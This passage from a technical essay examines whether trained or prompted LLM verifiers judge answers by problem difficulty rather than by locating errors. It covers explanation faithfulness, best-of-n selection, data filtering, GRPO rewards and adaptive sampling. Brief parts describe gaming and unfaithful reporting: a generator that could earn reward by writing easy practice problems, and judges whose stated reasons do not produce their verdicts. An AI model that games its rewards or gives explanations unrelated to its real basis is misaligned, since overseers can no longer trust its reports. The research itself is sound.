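On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier trained with this reward rejected 72.1 percent of the invalid ones, compared with 67.3 percent for a version trained on the verdict alone. It also accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Rewarding good reasons may improve the verdicts too, although DeepSeek saw no such effect and the gain here is fewer than five proofs.

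### When the explanation contradicts the verdict

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) gives three examples of a verifier that rejects an incorrect answer while its explanation endorses it. The verifier is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that judges its own answers and has had no training as a verifier. One problem is to count the triples (a, b, c) of whole numbers from 1 to 5 for which (a + b)(a + c)(b + c) is not divisible by 4. The correct count is 48, but the candidate answer is 54. The verifier's verdict is "incorrect", but its explanation first denies that the count is 54, then calculates 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 and concludes that the answer is correct.

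In the second example, about a watch that runs slow, the verifier's explanation rechecks the steps, finds no errors in the calculations, and endorses an answer of 187 when the right one is 359. In the third, the explanation endorses 6 when the right answer is 12. All three verdicts are right, but the explanations can't justify them.

The verifier could have reached these verdicts by guessing that answers to hard problems are incorrect. Wu and Raghunathan used only problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20 percent of attempts, including many it never solved, so "incorrect" was usually a safe guess. But the same verifier accepted a different incorrect answer, 14, to the problem about triples. If it had always judged that problem by its difficulty, it would have rejected both answers. Random variation between runs could also explain why it accepted one and rejected the other. Because the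 examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often the verifier gives either kind of verdict.

Wu and Raghunathan argue that a verifier trained on labels for final answers can learn that an answer is wrong without learning where the flaw is. They gave one copy of the model the reference solution, which makes errors easier to locate, and trained a second copy, which did not see the solution, to imitate the first copy's feedback. They also kept a reward for correct verdicts. A generator then revised its answers over 20 rounds of feedback. On problems it could occasionally solve, it reached 27.4 percent accuracy with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with the untrained one.

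Training on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Adding a reward for the quality of the feedback had little effect, but GPT-5.2 graded the feedback, whereas DeepSeek used a grader trained on experts' grades.

Even the trained verifier's explanations can be faulty. For the answer of 54, it correctly objects to the assumption that all three sums must be odd, but then mentions sums that are "even (but not both divisible by 2)", which is impossible. A valid objection is that the three sums add up to 2(a + b + c), which is even, so they cannot all be odd.

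Wu and Raghunathan tested the feedback separately by replacing the verifier's verdicts with the true labels. The untrained verifier's feedback raised the generator's accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare message that the answer seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points. So the feedback was useful, but some of it may have been general advice about the problem rather than a diagnosis of the answer.

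### Finding out why the reason is wrong

At least three things could lead a verifier to reject a wrong answer but give an incorrect reason. It may have predicted from the problem alone that the answer would be wrong. It may have detected a general sign of error in the answer, such as a final number that looked too large, but failed to find the mistake. Or it may have mistaken a correct step for an error in an answer that was wrong elsewhere.

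A verifier's written explanation often doesn't show whether the reasoning led to the verdict or was produced to justify it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a critic that objected to correct programs after tracing through the code wrongly. The faulty trace could have caused the objection, or the critic could have produced it to support an objection it was already going to make.

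Giving the verifier a correct answer to the same problem would help a developer check whether it rejected the incorrect answer for the right reason. The developer can also clarify the passage the verifier objected to, leaving the real mistake in place.

| Cause of the wrong reason | Correct answer to the same problem | Clearer version of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the problem | Rejected about as often | Still rejected |
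| Vague suspicion about the answer | Rejected less often | Still rejected |
| Misreading | Rejected if it has a similar passage | Rejected less often |

The swap matters most for the difficulty shortcut. Even detailed objections mean little if the verifier rejects the correct answer just as often.

### What a correctly located error shows

Suppose a verifier rejects an answer to the clips problem, objecting that the last line adds 48 and 24 to get 76. It could hardly have produced that objection from the problem alone, so it must have used the answer. The objection is much stronger evidence of that than the verdict, which has only two possible values.

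A verifier can sometimes name the right error by guessing. If a solution has ten steps and one is wrong, picking a step at random succeeds 10 percent of the time. Some mistakes are also predictable from the problem. If a generator often forgets to add April's clips to May's when a problem asks for the total, a verifier could learn to say that every answer makes this mistake. A developer can check for this by seeing whether the verifier makes the same objection to correct answers.

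The rule for matching a verifier's reported error to the actual one should therefore be strict. Kong and colleagues require the verifier to point to the right step, give essentially the same reason as the expert, and base its claim on what the proof contains. For proofs that a program can check, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives credit for a rejection only if the model reports the same error as the program.

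A verifier may correctly locate an error that didn't produce its verdict. It might reject an answer because the problem is hard, and only then look for a mistake. Most answers to hard problems are wrong, so it would often find one. That would show that the verifier can find errors, but it would have rejected the answer even if it had found none.

Experiments on other kinds of judges show that things other than the text can influence a judge's explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked prompted judges to compare two summaries and changed only the labels naming each summary's source. The judges shifted substantially towards the labels, on measures that included how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. They shifted less when they had to write down their evidence first and then score the summaries using only those notes.

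*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' private reasoning and found that it influenced their answers, though the models tended not to report this when asked. A developer could similarly edit a verifier's analysis by deleting its description of an error, or replacing it with a statement that the step is correct, and then let the verifier continue to a verdict. If it still rejects the answer just as often, the error it described probably wasn't the reason.

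Nie and colleagues designed a verifier whose verdict depends on specific errors. One model proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The verifier rejects a solution only if the second model confirms at least one such error.

The second model's training could still reward the shortcut. Every error proposed for a valid solution is labeled negative. For an invalid solution, Nie and colleagues keep only the errors that a model with access to the reference answer judged serious, and label those positive. All the errors kept for one solution therefore have the same label, so the second model could earn its reward by predicting whether the solution is valid, or whether the problem is hard, without examining the proposed error. Keeping some false or minor errors from invalid solutions as negative examples would make those predictions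 a less reliable guide to the label.

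## What the shortcut does when the verifier is used

How much harm the shortcut does depends on what the verifier is used for. In the example with solve rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a verifier that judges only by difficulty is 90 percent accurate. A verifier that checks each answer but misjudges 10 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of incorrect ones is equally accurate. The table compares both with a perfect verifier. Its last two columns describe a dataset that keeps every answer the verifier accepts.

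| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct after best-of-10 selection | Kept answers that are correct | Kept answers from hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only by difficulty | 90% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Checks the answer, with some errors | 90% | 71% | 90% | 18% |
| Perfect | 100% | 83% | 100% | 10% |

### Choosing among answers

In best-of-10 selection, the difficulty-only verifier chooses at random, so accuracy stays at 50 percent, the same as with no verifier. A perfect verifier succeeds whenever at least one of the ten answers is correct. The chance of this is nearly 100 percent on an easy problem and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, on a hard one, so its overall accuracy is 83 percent. The verifier that makes some errors reaches 71 percent. It falls furthest short of the perfect verifier on hard problems, where half the answers it accepts are wrong.

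A related method samples answers one at a time until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues introduced *verifier gain* to predict how much this helps:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − generator's accuracy

They compared this prediction with real resampling for 144 pairs of a generator and a prompted verifier. Each generator had up to ten attempts per problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate verifiers, but as measured by verifier gain, they benefited no more than weaker models from checking their own answers.

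The shortcut can inflate verifier gain because the formula pools the answers to all problems. Of the answers the difficulty-only verifier accepts, 90 percent are correct, compared with 50 percent of all the generator's answers, so its verifier gain is 40 points. In real resampling, it would accept the first answer to every easy problem and reject all ten answers to every hard one, leaving accuracy at 50 percent. The pooled formula leaves out problems on which the verifier accepts nothing, but the user still needs answers to them.

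In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this by calculating the share of correct answers separately for each problem and then averaging. If the verifier rejects every answer to a problem, they use the unfiltered answers. By this measure, the difficulty-only verifier produces no gain.

### Filtering training data

The difficulty-only verifier looks as good at filtering data as the verifier that checks answers. Both keep half the data, and 90 percent of what they keep is correct. But the difficulty-only verifier discards every answer to a hard problem, including the correct ones, which make up a tenth of all correct answers. A developer who inspected a sample of the kept answers might not notice that the hard problems are missing.

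The kept answers would also teach the generator very little. The filter keeps every answer to an easy problem, so the mix of correct and incorrect answers is the same one the generator already produces.

Even a perfect filter favours easy problems, which supply 90 percent of the answers it keeps in the example. *DART-Math* (2024) found the same bias in a mathematics dataset whose developers had kept only correct answers. The dataset was missing more than half of the hardest problems in its source, and the hardest problems that remained supplied only 10.5 percent of its answers. Many of the missing problems were probably solvable, because models given enough attempts could produce a correct answer to more than 99 percent of the problems in a related test set.

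Repeated filtering makes the imbalance worse. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) trained vision-language models on their own filtered answers over five rounds. The share of difficult problems kept shrinking, and performance improved at first but soon levelled off. A verifier that scored answers only by the difficulty of the problem would remove all the hard problems in the first round.

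### Rewarding a generator

In reinforcement learning, the generator samples answers, the verifier scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to one problem and subtracts the group's average score from each. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If the score is g(x) + h(x, y), as before, the problem-level part g cancels:

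advantage = g(x) + h(x, y) − (g(x) + average h) = h(x, y) − average h

A problem-level offset therefore does no harm, but a verifier whose score contains nothing else doesn't help train the generator. If eight answers to a hard problem all score 0.1, their average is 0.1 and every advantage is zero. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that such a group doesn't change the generator.

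In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One of their verifiers rewarded the model for naming the right decision and ignored its reasons. The model almost always did name the right decision, so the answers in each group usually got the same reward, and 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal. In one run with an exact verifier that scored the reasons, only 11 steps had this problem.

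On new access-control programs, explanation quality started at 0.731. It reached 0.871 with the exact verifier, averaged over two runs, but ended at 0.714 with the verifier that ignored the reasons. That verifier did read the decision, so it wasn't judging difficulty. But like a difficulty-only verifier, it couldn't distinguish between the answers the generator actually produced.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. It defines *reward variance* as the variance of a reward model's scores over one generator's answers to the same problem, which is the variance of h. The minimum training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount scales with the average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10, however accurately the reward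 model ranks the answers.

High reward variance doesn't make a reward good, however. In the example, the imperfect verifier's verdicts have a variance of 0.15 within each problem, compared with 0.09 for a perfect verifier, and the extra variance comes from its errors.

A verifier that relies almost entirely on difficulty can do more damage than one that relies on it completely. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies as changing what training optimises. Suppose a verifier's scores for eight answers to a hard problem range from 0.099 to 0.101, for reasons unrelated to correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of about 1, as large as if the verifier had clearly separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

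*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the resulting noise has a lower bound, which rises as the reward variance shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were free of noise.

Subtracting the group average removes the offset only if every answer in the group has it. In the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a response with no code received a fixed penalty of −0.25, whatever happened to the other rewards. If a difficulty-only verifier scored the remaining answers to a hard problem, they would all get 0.1, so the generator would learn to include code but not to write correct code.

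### Rewards that are not centred

If training uses the difficulty-only verifier's scores without subtracting an average, every sampled answer to an easy problem gets a push of 0.9 and every sampled answer to a hard one gets a push of 0.1. On average, the pushes within each problem cancel, so the generator doesn't learn more from the easy problems.

The reason is easiest to see if the generator has only two options on an easy problem, "correct" and "incorrect", and picks "correct" 90% of the time. Rewarding a correct answer moves it towards "correct" with a strength of 0.1, because that option is already likely and has little room to grow. Rewarding an incorrect answer moves it towards "incorrect" with a strength of 0.9. Correct answers are nine times as common, so if both get the same reward, the movements cancel on average, whatever the size of the reward.

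A single batch can still include unusually many incorrect answers by chance, and training then makes incorrect answers more likely. The offset therefore adds noise without giving training a consistent direction. Subtracting one average for the whole batch doesn't fix this, because every answer to an easy problem still gets a reward of +0.4 and every answer to a hard one gets −0.4.

The offset can have a consistent effect if the generator influences which problems it gets. For example, a generator that wrote its own practice problems could earn more reward by writing easy ones.

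### Ageing as the generator improves

A verifier that has learned a generator's solve rates goes out of date when the generator improves. Suppose the solve rate on hard problems rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and stays at 0.9 on easy ones. The difficulty-only verifier still rejects every answer to a hard problem, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent on hard problems and to 65 percent overall. The verifier that checks answers stays at 90 percent if the new answers are no harder to check.

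A developer who used the difficulty-only verifier as a filter might not notice the change, because 90 percent of the answers it keeps would still be correct. But it would discard 40 percent of correct answers, up from 10 percent.

Developers who choose training problems by solve rate face the same risk. *Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes filtering about 501,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. In the second of two filtering stages, the developers sampled 16 answers to each problem and removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved. They explain that a weaker model would probably have wrongly classified many difficult problems as unsolvable and discarded them.

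A verifier trained on balanced data is easier to update because the developer adds the log-odds of the solve rate separately. If the solve rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the developer can estimate the new rate and raise the log-odds score by 2.6 without retraining the verifier.

An outdated problem-level part doesn't affect best-of-n selection or training with GRPO, because it cancels in both, but the answer-level part can become outdated too. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator to the same problem, so problem difficulty couldn't help the judges choose between them. They trained some judges on answers from older generators that solved 17 to 26 percent of a set of olympiad-style problems. All of these judges did worse on answers from newer generators that solved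 42 to 50 percent. Training on the newer generators' answers instead improved accuracy by up to 7.6 points.

A fall in accuracy after a generator improves therefore doesn't by itself show that a verifier relied on difficulty. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar failure in using reward models to train a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. Reward models trained on the answers of a weaker or stronger generator became more accurate on their own validation data but didn't improve the 1.7-billion-parameter generator, while a reward model trained on that generator's own answers did. Either outdated solve rates or unfamiliar mistakes could explain this. If the training compared answers within groups, unfamiliar mistakes are the more likely cause, because errors in the solve rate would have cancelled.

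Retraining a verifier also requires labels from an independent source. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested this by updating an image-generation verifier between five rounds of training, using labels that the verifier itself had produced. Each update briefly improved the verifier's agreement with outside judges, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

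### Rejecting correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affects prompted verifiers. They used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured difficulty by the average solve rate across all 15 models. Where possible, they gave the verifiers equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

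The verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but how often they rejected incorrect answers showed no clear trend. The table compares this result with the predictions of three simple explanations.

| Explanation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier expects answers to hard problems to be wrong | Fewer | More |
| The verifier can't tell and guesses | Fewer | Fewer |
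| The verifier solves the problem wrongly and rejects answers that differ from its own | Fewer | About the same |
| **Observed** | **Fewer** | **No clear trend** |

The third explanation fits best and has direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often worked out their own solution and compared the answer with it. In 39.1 percent of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake, according to a language model that read the analyses.

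That leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained, so an association between hard problems and wrong answers could still contribute. Together with guessing, it could produce the observed pattern if it increased rejections of incorrect answers by as much as guessing reduced them.

On hard reasoning problems, however, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50 percent, the score for guessing or for giving every answer the same verdict. Neither an expectation nor guessing easily explains this. A verifier could score below 50 percent by making the same mistakes as the generators and accepting their wrong answers.

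The verdicts also depended on which model wrote the answer. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the incorrect mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every generator had sometimes answered incorrectly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain this gap. They found that stronger generators make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves.

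These results favour inability over a difficulty prior as the explanation for how prompted verifiers behave. They are weaker evidence about trained verifiers, which can learn solve rates from their labels.

### When knowing the difficulty helps

Some decisions require judging only the problem, such as whether to answer it at all. A system that declines problems it expects to get wrong could use the difficulty-only verifier to skip every hard one. It would then answer half the problems with 90 percent accuracy instead of all of them with 50 percent accuracy. It could also decide before generating an answer, which saves compute on the problems it skips.

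The difficulty-only verifier's probabilities can also be perfectly calibrated. For example, it could output 0.9 for answers to easy problems, if 90% of them are correct, and 0.1 for answers to hard problems, if 10% of them are correct. These probabilities would help someone decide whether to rely on a single answer.

Difficulty can also help decide how many answers to sample. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* presents a method that uses one signal to make this decision and another to choose the final answer. Both come from the logit gap, the generator's confidence score, which indicates difficulty early in an answer and correctness mainly near the end.

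The method samples answers to a problem until 32 of them have a high enough average logit gap over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256. Hard problems therefore usually get more samples. The method then takes a weighted vote over all the samples, including those whose early gap was too low. Samples that rank higher by average logit gap over their last 500 tokens get more weight.

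The table gives averages over the study's five generators and three sets of problems.

| How many answers | How they vote | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | Equally | 78.71% | 100% |
| Always 256 | Weighted by late confidence | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early confidence | Equally | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early confidence | Weighted by late confidence | 79.54% | 17.6% |

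The full method reached 79.54 percent accuracy, compared with 78.71 percent for an equal vote among 256 answers, and generated 82.4 percent fewer tokens. The early, problem-level signal accounted for the entire reduction in tokens, but lowered accuracy by 0.27 points when the votes counted equally. Weighting the votes by the late, answer-level signal then added 1.10 points without changing the number of tokens. With early allocation, this weighting improved accuracy for four of the five generators and barely changed it for the other.

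These figures don't show how much of the saving came from giving hard problems more samples. Sampling fewer answers to every problem would also have saved tokens, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

A system can also find out how hard a problem is by trying to solve it. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) studied systems in which a reward model that uses little compute ranks candidate answers, and a check that uses more, such as running a program's tests, confirms whether one is correct. They warn that a difficulty predictor trained on past problems may fail when the mix of problems changes. Their method instead keeps sampling answers and checking the highest-ranked ones until one passes.

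The adaptive method solved every problem for which the generator had produced a correct answer. It used 2.9 times less compute on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on programming problems than the fixed numbers of samples and checks that achieved this with the least compute.

The method still needs a reward model that can rank answers to the same problem. Suppose sampling and scoring an answer takes 1 unit of work, and checking it takes 100. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.1, a system needs ten answers on average to get a correct one. If the reward model's scores depend only on the problem's difficulty, the system has to check each answer, which takes an average of 1,010 units. If the reward model identifies correct answers perfectly, the system needs only one check, and the average is 110. On a problem with a solve rate of 0.9, the averages are about 112 and 101.
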